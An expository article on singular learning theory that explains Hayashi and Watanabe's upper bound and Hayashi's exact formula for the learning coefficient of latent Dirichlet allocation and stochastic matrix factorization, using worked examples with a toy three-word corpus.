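# Hayashi and Watanabe's learning coefficient bound for stochastic matrix factorization and latent Dirichlet allocation

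## Topic models and the constant that governs their prediction error

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a statistical model for collections of documents in which each document mixes several topics and each topic is a probability distribution over the words of a vocabulary. David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced it in 2003 for natural language processing, and people have since used it in computer vision, marketing research and geology. Users have to choose the number of topics before fitting the model, usually without knowing the right number. Bayesian inference then yields a prediction for the next word, and a single constant, the learning coefficient λ, governs how quickly that prediction improves as the text grows. After n words the expected error is about λ/n, so a model with half the λ reaches the same error with roughly half the text.

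For LDA this constant was unknown until recently. Hayashi and Watanabe (2017), in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation and Stochastic Matrix Factorization*, showed that LDA has the same λ as a matrix factorization problem, and bounded λ from above. The preprint appeared in September 2017, and SN Computer Science published the paper in 2020. Naoki Hayashi alone later derived the exact value in *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Hayashi, 2020), a preprint of August 2020 that Neural Networks published in May 2021. Both results are in Hayashi's doctoral thesis under Sumio Watanabe at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, *Statistical Learning Theory of Parameter-Restricted Singular Models* (Hayashi, 2021).

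### Words, topics and documents

A simple topic model might have a vocabulary of three words (curry, rice, lambda), two topics (food and coding) and two documents. Document 1 is 80% food and 20% coding, and document 2 is 30% food and 70% coding. With made-up word probabilities for each topic, the whole model fits in a small table.

| Word | Food topic | Coding topic | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
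| curry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| rice | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| lambda | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

Two random draws produce each word of document 1. The first picks a topic, food with probability 0.8 or coding with probability 0.2, and the second picks a word from that topic's column. The probability of "curry" is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. An observer sees the words and knows which document each came from, but never sees the topics.

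In general there are M words in the vocabulary, N documents and H topics. The M × H matrix A holds the word probabilities, so that its entry a_ik is the probability of word i given topic k. The H × N matrix B holds the mixing proportions, with b_kj the probability of topic k in document j. The probability of word i in document j is then

a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + … + a_iH b_Hj,

which is exactly the (i, j) entry of the matrix product AB. In the table, the two topic columns are A and the two document columns are AB.

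Every column of A and B is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The set of all such lists of a given length is a simplex, and a matrix whose columns all lie in a simplex is called stochastic. The product AB is also stochastic. Stochastic matrix factorization (SMF) writes a given stochastic matrix as a product AB of two stochastic matrices. It closely resembles LDA without the randomness of the words. Since the last entry of each column follows from the others, A has (M − 1)H free entries and B has (H − 1)N. The total number of free parameters is d = (M − 1)H + (H − 1)N, which is six in the example.

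The data cannot determine all six free entries of A and B, because the two columns of AB have only two free entries each, four in all. Quite different topics can produce the same four numbers. Suppose we replace the food topic with a blend of 80% food and 20% coding, which has word probabilities 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22. Document 1 is then entirely the blended topic, and document 2 is 37.5% blend and 62.5% coding, but the word probabilities in both documents are unchanged. More generally, AB = (AP)(P⁻¹B) for any invertible H × H matrix P, and whenever AP and P⁻¹B are still stochastic, they are another valid factorization. Adams, who applied SMF to images and text, imposed further conditions on these products and called the conditions natural. In the thesis, Hayashi considers it unclear whether they are natural and does not assume them.

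The problem is worse when the model has more topics (H) than the truth (H0). If H0 = 1, both documents have the same word distribution. A model with H = 2 can match the truth in more than one way. One way is to give the first topic the true distribution and the second topic no weight in either document, so the second topic can be any distribution. Another is to give both topics the true distribution, so the mixing proportions can take any values. The exact answers therefore form families that cross each other, and the usual statistical theory does not hold at the crossings.

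### Regular and singular models

Bayesian inference starts with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over the parameters, here w = (A, B). After n words have been observed, reweighting the prior by the probability of those words under each w gives the posterior. The Bayesian prediction p* is the average of the model's word distributions over the posterior. Its generalization error G_n is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution q to p*, which is the average under q of log(q/p*). G_n is never negative, and it is zero only when p* equals q.

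The free energy F_n measures how well the model as a whole accounts for the words already seen. It is defined as F_n = −log Z_n, where the marginal likelihood Z_n is the probability of the observed words averaged over the prior. Statisticians use free energy to compare models and prefer the model with the lower value.

In a regular model different parameters always give different distributions, and the log-likelihood near the truth looks like a quadratic bowl that curves upward in every direction. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution as n grows, and each of the d parameters adds the same amount to the error:

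E[G_n] = d/(2n) + o(1/n),

F_n = nS_n + (d/2) log n + O_p(1).

Here S_n is the empirical entropy, the average of −log q over the observed words, and O_p(1) is a remainder bounded in probability. The (d/2) log n penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) comes from this expansion.

LDA is a singular model. Different parameters can give the same distribution, the bowl has flat directions, and no normal distribution approximates the posterior however much text comes in. Watanabe proved that the expansions survive in a modified form, provided that some parameter in the model reproduces the truth:

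E[G_n] = λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n) + o(1/(n log n)),

F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The multiplicity m is a positive integer, and a regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1. The same constant λ appears in both lines because, as Hayashi derives, the expected error in predicting one more word, plus the entropy of the true distribution, equals the expected increase in free energy from n words to n + 1. Over that step, λ log n increases by about λ/n.

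The term nS_n is the same for every model, so models that contain the true distribution are compared by λ log n. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025) recall in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* that λ is positive and at most d/2, and that a smooth prior that is positive everywhere does not affect it. The true distribution does affect it. Factor analysis explains p correlated measurements by a few hidden factors, and the one-factor model has d = 2p parameters when p is at least three. Drton and colleagues prove a formula that gives λ = p, the regular value, for a typical true distribution with one factor. If the true distribution has no factor, the same model has λ = 3p/4. A surplus factor, like a surplus topic, therefore raises λ by less than its parameter count would suggest.

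### The zeta function and its largest pole

To find λ for a given model and truth, let K(w) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model with parameter w. It is zero exactly where the model is right. The zeta function is the integral

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

a function of one complex number z. The integral converges when the real part of z is positive, and analytic continuation extends ζ to the rest of the complex plane, apart from certain poles where it blows up. The poles are all negative rational numbers. The largest of them, the one nearest zero, is −λ, and its order is m. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT).

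The simplest case has one parameter a, uniform on [0,1], with K = a². Then

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ a^(2z) da = 1/(2z + 1).

The only pole is at z = −1/2 and has order one, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. This λ matches the value d/2 expected for a quadratic minimum, since a² is quadratic and d = 1.

Now let there be two parameters, each uniform on [0,1], and K = a²b². The integral splits into two equal factors:

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ a^(2z) da × ∫₀¹ b^(2z) db = 1/(2z + 1)².

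The pole is again at −1/2, but it now has order two, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, although d/2 = 1. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives a rule for all products of powers, which confirms both results. Under a flat prior, λ is the smallest value of 1/(exponent), and m is the number of variables that attain it.

The product a²b² arises in a small example with one surplus topic. The example has a single document over two words, and the true probability of "curry" is p0. The first topic is fixed at the true distribution. The second topic gives "curry" the probability p0 + a and has weight b in the document, so the model's probability of "curry" is (1 − b)p0 + b(p0 + a) = p0 + ab. Near a true distribution without zero probabilities, K behaves like the squared error in the word probabilities, and hence like a²b². It is zero when a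 = 0, where the second topic duplicates the first, and when b = 0, where the document doesn't use the second topic. These two lines cross at the origin.

λ can also be understood through volume. Let V(t) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) < t. As t shrinks to zero, log V(t)/log t tends to λ, by a theorem quoted in Hayashi's thesis. For K = a², the condition is a < √t, so V(t) = √t. For K = a²b², the condition is ab < √t, and the area of that region is √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)), which has an extra logarithmic factor because the region extends along both axes. After n words, the parameters that remain plausible are roughly those with K below 1/n. Their prior probability is of order (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ, and its negative logarithm gives the terms λ log n − (m − 1) log log n of the free energy. With n = 1000 and K = a²b², these terms total 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52, compared with 6.91 for a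 regular model with two parameters, leaving out bounded terms in both cases.

K is rarely a product of powers in a model's original coordinates. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable changes of coordinates will bring K into that form, one patch of the parameter space at a time. For K = a² + b², the substitution b = ab′ is enough. It turns K into a²(1 + b′²), and the change of area adds a factor of a, so the integrand contains a^(2z+1) and the pole moves to −1. This gives λ = 1, the regular value. In general, λ is the smallest value found on any patch. The theorem guarantees that the coordinates exist, but no standard method finds them, so researchers have had to work out λ for one family of models at a time.

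### Two rules for comparing coefficients

Two rules often make a full resolution unnecessary. First, if K₁(w) ≤ K₂(w) for every w and the prior is the same, then λ₁ ≤ λ₂, because the set where K₂ < t lies inside the set where K₁ < t and so has no larger volume. Second, multiplying K by a positive constant changes neither λ nor m. Together, these rules imply that if K₂ lies everywhere between two positive multiples of K₁, the two functions have the same λ and m. One can therefore replace a complicated divergence with a simple polynomial that bounds it in this way, or with a larger function that is easier to handle when an upper bound on λ is enough.

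The other rule is about sums. Suppose K(u, v) = K₁(u) + K₂(v), where u and v have no variable in common and are independent under the prior. Then

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

The two formulas hold because exp(−nK) factors into a part in u and a part in v, so the integrals multiply and their logarithms add. Matching the log n and log log n terms then gives the formulas. A sum of d separate squares thus has λ = d/2 and m = 1, as in the regular case. The formulas can fail when terms share variables. In a²b² + a²c², both terms contain a, and adding their coefficients would give 1, whereas the true value is 1/2.

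The two rules are enough to find λ for the corpus of curry, rice and lambda. There H = H0 = 2, and B is invertible because the two documents mix the topics in different proportions. Changing A alone can then move the four free entries of AB independently, so these entries can serve as four of the six coordinates. Changing the other two coordinates leaves AB unchanged. K therefore lies between multiples of a sum of four separate squares, and λ = 4 × ½ = 2, whereas the parameter count would give d/2 = 3. After 1000 words the expected error is about 0.002 instead of 0.003. This method fails when the model has a surplus topic, because the errors then enter as sums of products like ab, and the same entry of A or B appears in many of them.

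## Why the two models share a learning coefficient, and how it was bounded

In the curry example, a sum of squared errors could replace the divergence K. The same replacement works for every LDA model whose true word probabilities are all positive, and it is all that connects LDA to SMF. Hayashi and Watanabe use it to prove the equivalence in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation and Stochastic Matrix Factorization*, so they can bound λ for the matrix problem alone.

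### From divergence to squared error

Let A0 and B0 be the true matrices, with H0 topics, where H0 is the smallest number of topics that reproduces the true distribution. The (i, j) entry of A0B0 is the true probability of word i in document j. Let q_j be the share of all words that come from document j. The model predicts each word given its document, so its divergence from the truth is a weighted average over documents:

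K(A, B) = Σ_j q_j Σ_i (A0B0)_ij log[(A0B0)_ij / (AB)_ij].

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between column j of A0B0 and column j of AB. The unseen topic of each word no longer appears, and the parameters matter only through the product AB.

Factorizing a known matrix involves no chance, so SMF needs a probability model before it can have a prediction error. Suppose each observation is a whole matrix, equal to A0B0 plus independent normal noise of variance one in every entry. The divergence is then half of ‖AB − A0B0‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The factor of one half does not change λ, so the learning coefficient of SMF is that of ‖AB − A0B0‖².

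A lemma of Matsuda and Watanabe from 2003 connects the two functions. According to Hayashi, they derived it to find λ for mixtures of categorical distributions, which are distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Let p_i be the true probabilities of M outcomes, all positive, and let w_i be the model's probabilities. The lemma gives positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that

c₁ Σ (w_i − p_i)² ≤ Σ p_i log(p_i/w_i) ≤ c₂ Σ (w_i − p_i)².

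The reason is short. Both lists sum to one, so adding Σ (w_i − p_i) to the divergence adds zero, and the result can be rearranged as

Σ p_i log(p_i/w_i) = Σ p_i f(w_i/p_i), with f(t) = t − 1 − log t.

The function f is zero at t = 1, positive everywhere else, and close to ½(t − 1)² near t = 1. The ratio f(t)/(t − 1)² therefore stays between two positive constants as long as t is bounded away from zero and infinity. The ratio t = w_i/p_i can't exceed 1/p_i. It can approach zero, where the logarithm diverges, but such a model is far from the truth, and only parameters close to the truth affect λ.

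Near the true distribution, each squared error contributes to the divergence with weight 1/(2p_i), where p_i is the true probability. In document 1 of the curry corpus, the true probabilities are 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22, so the weights are 1.14, 1.47 and 2.27. A model that gives 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22 has a total squared error of 0.0008 and a divergence of about 0.00105, which is 1.3 times as large. The lemma needs positive probabilities because the weight grows without limit as a true probability approaches zero.

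The q_j are positive constants, so applying the lemma to every column bounds K(A, B) above and below by positive multiples of ‖AB − A0B0‖². LDA and SMF therefore have the same λ and m by the comparison rule.

λ therefore does not depend on how the words are spread over the documents, as long as every document has a positive share. A document with 1% of the text affects λ as much as one with half of it, although much more text is presumably needed before λ/n becomes accurate. The n observations are single words in LDA and entire noisy matrices in SMF, but the expected error in predicting the next observation is about λ/n in both.

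### The upper bound

For M ≥ 2, N ≥ 2 and H ≥ H0 ≥ 1, Hayashi and Watanabe prove that

λ ≤ ½[M − 1 + (H0 − 1)(M + N − 3) + (H − H0)·min{M − 1, N}].

One topic serves as a reference and contributes a term of M − 1, the number of its free word probabilities. Each further true topic contributes M + N − 3, and each surplus topic contributes the smaller of M − 1 and N. For the curry corpus, with M = 3, N = 2 and H = H0 = 2, the bound is ½(2 + 2) = 2, the value found earlier by hand.

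Hayashi says the method combines inequalities between matrix norms with exact values of λ in small cases.

The columns of AB and A0B0 all sum to one, so each column of the error AB − A0B0 sums to zero. The last entry in each column is therefore minus the sum of the others, and its square is at most M − 1 times the sum of their squares. Deleting the last row changes the total squared error by at most a constant factor, so λ stays the same.

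**Comparing topics with a reference topic.** Take topic H as the reference and let u_ik = a_ik − a_iH be the amount by which topic k exceeds it on word i. Since the topic proportions in a document sum to one,

(AB)_ij = a_iH + Σ_{k<H} u_ik b_kj.

In the curry corpus, with coding as the reference, the food topic has 0.3 more "curry", and document 1 has 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44, as before. Doing the same for the truth, with topic H0 as the reference and a superscript 0 for true values, turns the error in entry (i, j) into

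c_i + Σ_{k<H0} (u_ik b_kj − u⁰_ik b⁰_kj) + Σ_{H0≤k<H} u_ik b_kj,

where c_i = a_iH − a⁰_iH0 is the error in the reference topic. The first sum runs over the remaining true topics and the second over the surplus topics. This change of variables preserves volume, so it doesn't affect λ either.

The inequality (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y² separates the true topics from the surplus topics. Here x is the part of the error that comes from the reference and the true topics, and y is the part from the surplus topics. Replacing (x + y)² with 2x² + 2y² gives a function at least as large, so by the comparison rule its λ is an upper bound on the original λ. The two terms of the new function share no variables, so the sum rule applies.

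The sum rule also requires the two sets of variables to be independent, and they aren't quite, because the proportions in each document must sum to one. But it is enough to consider a small box of parameters around a single exact solution, since the variables can vary independently within it. A convenient solution has the true topics in place and every surplus topic equal to the reference topic with weight zero. Restricting the prior to the box can raise λ but never lower it, so an upper bound found within the box also holds for the full prior.

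A similar inequality separates the surplus topics from one another, up to another constant factor. A single surplus topic then contributes the sum of u_i²b_j² over all i < M and all j, which equals ‖u‖²‖b‖². The zeta function factors into an integral over the M − 1 entries of u, whose largest pole is at −(M − 1)/2, and one over the N entries of b, whose largest pole is at −N/2. The pole nearer zero gives ½ min{M − 1, N}. The two terms in the minimum count the numbers fixed when the surplus topic copies the reference topic (M − 1) or has no weight in any document (N).

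**Bounding the true part.** Let x_i now be the error that the reference and true topics produce for word i in document 1, and use x_i as a coordinate in place of c_i. In any other document the error is

x_i + Σ_{k<H0} (u_ik v_kj − u⁰_ik v⁰_kj), with v_kj = b_kj − b_k1.

All these errors are small exactly when both the x_i and the sums are small, so we can treat the x_i and the sums separately without changing the learning coefficient. The M − 1 squares x_i² contribute (M − 1)/2 to it.

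The proof then splits the sums once more, into one part for each true topic. For each topic, the product of a column of M − 1 numbers and a row of N − 1 numbers has to match a given product. If the given product is not zero, one row and one column of it that cross at a non-zero entry determine all its other entries. Together they contain (M − 1) + (N − 1) − 1 = M + N − 3 entries, and each contributes ½. If a true topic has the same proportion in every document, its v⁰ is zero and it contributes only (N − 1)/2, which is no larger than (M + N − 3)/2. Adding up all the contributions gives the bound.

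### Where the bound loses precision

Dropping the row and changing the coordinates don't loosen the bound. The splits can, because they count errors that cancel in the model. Suppose the true topics make "curry" 0.05 too likely in some document and a surplus topic makes it 0.05 too unlikely. The model then gives the word its correct probability, but the split function still gives 2(0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.01. The split function is therefore positive at some exact solutions, and with fewer solutions λ can only stay the same or rise.

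A surplus topic and the reference topic can, for example, cancel each other. If the surplus topic has the same weight in every document, it shifts all the documents' word probabilities by the same amounts, and a change in the reference topic can undo the shift. It would therefore be enough for the N − 1 differences in that weight between documents to vanish. The bound counts all N weights because its derivation separates the surplus topics before using this cancellation.

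Changes to the true topics can also cancel out. Blending the food topic with the coding topic, as in the earlier example, only rescales the single difference u and the corresponding row v, leaving their product unchanged. But with three or more true topics, a blend can change several of the separate products without changing their sum, and the split function then counts a valid factorization as wrong. Two surplus topics can offset each other in the same way, when one has more "curry" than the reference and the other has less. The total effect of these cancellations on the bound became clear only with the exact formula.

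### Three cases with exact values

When nothing has to be split, the argument gives λ itself. With H = H0 = 1 every document consists entirely of the one topic, B is a row of ones, and only the M − 1 free word probabilities are unknown. The model is regular and

λ = (M − 1)/2.

With H = H0 = 2 there is one reference topic, one difference and no surplus topic, so the bound is again exact:

λ = ½(M − 1 + M + N − 3) = M − 2 + N/2.

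The case H = 2 and H0 = 1 is the smallest with a surplus topic. Taking the error in document 1 as a coordinate before any split reduces the squared error, up to constant factors, to

Σ_i x_i² + (Σ_i u_i²)(Σ_{j≥2} v_j²),

where i runs over M − 1 words and v_j is the difference between the first topic's proportions in documents j and 1. The first sum contributes (M − 1)/2 and the product contributes ½ min{M − 1, N − 1}. Together,

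λ = min{M − 1, (M + N − 2)/2}.

The minimum again reflects two ways the model can match the true distribution. Either the two topics are the same, or all the documents mix them in the same proportions. The minimum is M − 1 when M ≤ N and (M + N − 2)/2 when M > N. When M = N, both ways give the same value, and the multiplicity is two.

The March 2019 version of the preprint uses M for the number of documents and N for the vocabulary size. Its theorem statement also assigns the two values to the wrong cases, although the proof of the corresponding lemma contains the correct minimum. The later exact formula in Hayashi's thesis agrees with this minimum and with the other two special cases.

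The correction matters for judging the bound, which in this case is ½(M − 1 + min{M − 1, N}). When M ≤ N, this equals M − 1, so the bound is tight, contrary to a remark in the preprint. With a vocabulary of 1000 words and 2000 documents, the bound and the exact value are both 999. With only 50 documents, the exact value is 524 and the bound is 524.5, because the bound counts N weights instead of N − 1 differences.

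### Comparison with a regular model

The bound is lower than the regular value d/2 by

½(H − H0)·max{M − 1, N} + H0 − 1.

The bound is lower than half the parameter count because it omits some parameters. The reference topic has M − 1 free parameters, and each of the other H − 1 topics has M + N − 1, consisting of M − 1 word probabilities and N proportions. For each surplus topic, the bound counts only the smaller of M − 1 and N, which lowers it by half the larger. For each true topic, it counts M + N − 3, two fewer than the full count, which lowers it by one. One of the two omitted parameters is the topic's proportion in document 1, because the reference topic can compensate for any change in it. The other is the scale, since doubling u and halving v leaves their product unchanged.

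Most of the reduction comes from surplus topics. The table below is for M = 10, N = 5 and H0 = 2, the dimensions Hayashi later used in a numerical experiment.

| Topics in the model (H) | Upper bound on λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 18 | 32.5 |

Each surplus topic raises the bound by 2.5 and d/2 by 7. In a real corpus, the difference between these increases depends on how the vocabulary size compares with the number of documents. If the vocabulary is much larger, a surplus topic adds about N/2 to the bound, regardless of how many words it could redistribute. If there are far more documents than words, it adds about M/2.

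An upper bound on λ also bounds the expected error and the penalty in the free energy, up to the smaller terms in their expansions. For the five-topic case in the table, with 10,000 words, the leading term of the Bayesian error is at most 0.0018, compared with 0.00325 for a regular model of the same size.

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation predicts from the single most probable parameter instead of averaging over the posterior. Its expected error also has a leading term μ/n, and Hayashi cites a theorem of Watanabe that λ < d/2 < μ for a singular model with the same prior. To leading order, Bayesian prediction therefore has a lower expected error than MAP by more than (d/2 − λ)/n. Because the bound is at least λ, substituting it for λ gives a reduction that is guaranteed even when the exact value is unknown, which is 0.00145 in this example.

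### Binary data and Markov chains

The equivalence depends very little on the data being text, and Hayashi and Watanabe extend it to two other kinds of data. In one, each observation is a matrix of zeros and ones whose entry (i, j) follows a Bernoulli distribution, with probability (AB)_ij of being one. If the true probabilities lie strictly between zero and one, the divergence for each entry again lies between multiples of the squared error in its probability. The squared errors sum to ‖AB − A0B0‖², so the bound carries over unchanged.

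The other extension is to Markov chains, sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. For a chain with M states, column j of the transition matrix holds the probabilities of the next state when the current state is j. Writing this matrix as AB with few topics gives a low-rank chain, in which the current state determines the odds of some hidden class and the class determines the odds of the next state. Current states now play the part of documents, so N = M, and the long-run share of time in state j replaces q_j. If the chain keeps returning to every state, the bound becomes

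λ ≤ ½[M − 1 + (H0 − 1)(2M − 3) + (H − H0)(M − 1)].

For 100 states and H = H0 = 5, the upper bound on the learning coefficient is 443.5. A chain with an unrestricted transition matrix is regular and has 9900 free parameters, so its coefficient is half that number, 4950. It would therefore need at least eleven times as many observed transitions to predict the next state equally well.

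## What the simplex constraints do, and how the exact value was found

The upper bound is loose because splitting the error treats some exact factorizations as wrong. Finding λ itself requires counting the directions in which A and B can change while AB stays the same. When the model has the right number of topics and no constraints, there are H² such directions, one for each entry of the invertible matrix P in AB = (AP)(P⁻¹B). The simplex constraints allow only some choices of P. In *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation and Stochastic Matrix Factorization*, Hayashi and Watanabe left open the dimension of the set of allowed P.

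They did have a count for H = H0 = 2, where A and B have 2M + 2N entries and the exact value of λ gives 2λ = 2M + N − 4. The difference is N + 4, compared with H² = 4 for unconstrained matrices.

### Counting the redundant directions

Suppose that H = H0, that H is no larger than M or N, and that the true A and B have full rank and no zero entries. Since every column of A sums to one, each column of AP has the same sum as the corresponding column of P, so the columns of AP sum to one exactly when those of P do. The columns of P⁻¹ then also sum to one, and so do those of P⁻¹B. Requiring the columns of P to sum to one puts H conditions on its H² entries and leaves H² − H directions. Non-negativity removes none of these, because all entries of AP and P⁻¹B stay positive if P is close enough to the identity matrix.

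There is one direction for each ordered pair of topics. In the curry corpus, we can blend a little of the coding topic into the food topic, or a little of the food topic into the coding topic, and adjust the mixing proportions to compensate. In every other direction AB changes in proportion to the step, so the squared error grows quadratically and the direction contributes ½ to λ. Hence

λ = d/2 − H(H − 1)/2.

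For the curry corpus this is 3 − 1 = 2, as before. The formula also accounts for the N + 4. The column sums of A and B impose N + 2 equations, and the other two directions come from P.

Unconstrained factorization has (M + N)H parameters and H² redundant directions, so its learning coefficient λ is ½[(M + N)H − H²]. The sum-to-one equations remove H + N parameters, but they also remove H redundant directions, so λ falls by only N/2. The H equations on A don't affect the error because they only fix the scale of each topic. Without them, one could double a column of A and halve the matching row of B without changing AB. The N equations on B lower λ because they fix the total of each column of AB, which an unconstrained model would have to learn.

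With H = H0, the upper bound exceeds the exact value by (H − 1)(H − 2)/2, which is 0 for two topics, 1 for three and 36 for ten. The excess comes from the blends that the split between true topics rules out. There are (H − 1)(H − 2) ordered pairs of differences to blend, and each contributes ½ to the excess. For the Markov chain with 100 states and five hidden classes, the exact coefficient is 437.5 and the bound is 443.5.

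This count doesn't extend directly to surplus topics, because the crossing families of exact factorizations can have different dimensions.

### From LDA to unconstrained factorization

Hayashi found the exact value by replacing the inequalities in the earlier proof with equivalences. The proof starts in the same way, and the error for word i in document j is again

c_i + Σ_{k<H} u_ik b_kj − Σ_{k<H0} u⁰_ik b⁰_kj,

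where c_i is the error in the reference topic and u_ik is the difference between topic k and the reference. The earlier proof separated the true topics from the surplus topics at this point. Hayashi keeps them together and takes the whole error for word i in document 1, surplus topics included, as a new coordinate x_i in place of c_i. In any other document the error is x_i + g_ij, with

g_ij = Σ_{k<H} u_ik v_kj − Σ_{k<H0} u⁰_ik v⁰_kj and v_kj = b_kj − b_k1.

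Here g_ij is the error in the difference between documents j and 1. Both substitutions appear in the earlier proof for the case H = 2 and H0 = 1, and Hayashi applies them to any number of topics.

The total squared error is now the sum of all x_i² and all (x_i + g_ij)². Replacing each (x_i + g_ij)² with g_ij² leaves λ unchanged, because two inequalities hold:

(x + g)² ≤ 2x² + 2g²,

g² ≤ 2(x + g)² + 2x².

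Each of the two total errors is therefore at most a constant multiple of the other. The second inequality is useful because x² is part of the total error. The earlier proof had only an inequality of the first kind when it split off the surplus topics.

Hayashi makes the same argument with polynomial ideals. The ideal generated by a list of polynomials is the set of all sums formed by multiplying each polynomial in the list by any polynomial and adding the products. The list of all x_i and x_i + g_ij generates the same ideal as the list of all x_i and g_ij, and two lists that generate the same ideal have sums of squares with the same λ and m.

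Once the v_kj are coordinates, the H − 1 proportions b_k1 in document 1 no longer appear in the error. We can collect the u_ik in a matrix U of size (M − 1) × (H − 1) and the v_kj in a matrix V of size (H − 1) × (N − 1). The error is then equivalent to

Σ x_i² + ‖UV − U0V0‖².

Each column of U0V0 is the difference between the true word probabilities in some document and those in document 1, with the last word left out. In the curry corpus, U0V0 has a single column, with −0.15 for "curry" and −0.15 for "rice", so its rank r is 1. With H0 topics, r is normally H0 − 1.

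The two terms share no variables, so their coefficients add. The first is a sum of M − 1 separate squares. The second is the squared error of matrix factorization (MF), the same problem with real entries and no constraints. Write λ_MF(M, N, H, r) for its coefficient when H factors have to reproduce an M × N matrix of rank r. Then

λ = (M − 1)/2 + λ_MF(M − 1, N − 1, H − 1, r),

and the multiplicity is that of the MF problem. For the curry corpus both terms equal 1.

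### The exact value in every case

Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe had already determined λ_MF for all sizes and ranks in 2005, while studying reduced rank regression. That model predicts N outputs from M inputs through H hidden units, using only linear maps and adding normal noise. Its predictions depend only on the product of two parameter matrices, which leads to the same squared error. Their result agrees with a separate calculation for particular sizes in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024).

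Substituting their formulas gives Hayashi's theorem, which holds for M ≥ 2, N ≥ 2 and H ≥ H0 ≥ 1.

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| M + H < N + r + 1 | ½[MH + (N − H)(r + 1)] − N/2 | 1 |
| N + H < M + r + 1 | ½[NH + (M − H)(r + 1)] − N/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r + 1 | ½MN − N/2 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + N + H + r + 1 is even | ⅛[2(H + r + 1)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r + 1)²] − N/2 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + N + H + r + 1 is odd | ⅛[2(H + r + 1)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r + 1)² + 1] − N/2 | 2 |

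Dropping the −N/2 and replacing r + 1 with r throughout the table gives λ_MF(M, N, H, r). The theorem therefore has a second form,

λ = λ_MF(M, N, H, r + 1) − N/2.

The theorem is correct, but its derivation in both the article and the thesis has an extra +1 in the first two cases. When H = H0 = 1 and M < N, the theorem's first row gives the known value (M − 1)/2, whereas the extra 1 would make it M/2.

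Hayashi interprets N/2 as the coefficient of a regular model with N parameters. Unconstrained factorization must learn all MN entries of AB, but in LDA the last entry of each of the N columns follows from the others. Hayashi stresses that this is not a proof, since the parameters are the entries of A and B, and the constraints remove H + N of those. The extra H correspond to the scales of the topics, as in the count for H = H0.

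In most real corpora one of the first two rows applies. If r = H0 − 1, the first row requires that documents outnumber vocabulary words by more than the number of surplus topics, and the second requires that vocabulary words outnumber documents by more than that number. Each surplus topic adds (M − H0)/2 to λ in the first case, where it adds (M − 1)/2 to the bound, and (N − H0)/2 to λ in the second, where it adds N/2 to the bound.

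The whole table also follows from a count of conditions, although Hayashi doesn't present it this way. Let s = H − 1 − r, which is normally the number of surplus topics. In one kind of exact solution, a of these topics have words of their own but don't contribute to the differences between documents. The word probabilities of the other s − a topics are combinations of those of the remaining topics. Such a family has to satisfy

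a(N − 1 − r) + (s − a)(M − 1 − r − a)

conditions beyond those for the true topics. The true topics can compensate for r of the differences, which is why r is subtracted. Let C be the smallest value of this expression over whole numbers a from 0 up to the smaller of s and M − 1 − r. Then

λ = ½[M − 1 + r(M + N − 2 − r) + C].

The expression is quadratic in *a*, and minimizing it gives the rows of the table. If two neighbouring values of *a* both give the minimum, m = 2. Counting conditions in this way proves only an upper bound on λ, because λ could be lower where families cross. Aoyagi and Watanabe's result implies that λ is not lower there.

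### Why non-negativity does not raise the coefficient

Unlike the sum-to-one equations, non-negativity removes part of the parameter space without reducing the number of parameters. This raises λ if it removes too much of the space near the most singular solution, where λ is lowest.

Non-negative matrix factorization requires non-negative entries but doesn't fix their sums. Hayashi proves in the thesis that the non-negativity constraint strictly raises λ in some cases, including when the true matrix is all zeros. The smallest example has a single entry and two factors, so K = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)². If the factors' entries can be any real numbers, the two products can cancel, and λ = ½. If they can't be negative, K is zero only when both products are zero. K is then equivalent to u₁²v₁² + u₂²v₂², and λ = 1.

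In LDA the entries of U and V are differences between probabilities, so they can be negative. Hayashi concludes from this that the coefficient of unconstrained factorization applies. That conclusion also requires the most singular solution to occur in the interior of the simplices. The proof doesn't give such a solution, but duplicating a topic produces one.

Suppose we add a third topic to the curry corpus, with the same word probabilities as the coding topic, and give it a weight of 5% in both documents. Document 1 is then 80% food, 15% coding and 5% copy, and document 2 is 30% food, 65% coding and 5% copy. Each document's word probabilities are unchanged. With coding as the reference, the copy has u = 0 because its words are the same, and v = 0 because its weight is the same in both documents. Exact solutions of every kind counted above come arbitrarily close to a solution of this form,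 so λ is lowest there.

All the entries of A and B in this solution are positive, so any small change that preserves the sums is allowed, including changes that make u or v negative. Errors from different topics can therefore cancel, just as they do for real matrices. If A0 and B0 have no zero entries, the same construction works for any number of surplus topics. It copies the reference topic as often as necessary and gives each copy the same small weight in every document.

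### Ten words and five documents

The table compares the exact value with the bound and the regular value for M = 10, N = 5 and H0 = 2, so that r = 1.

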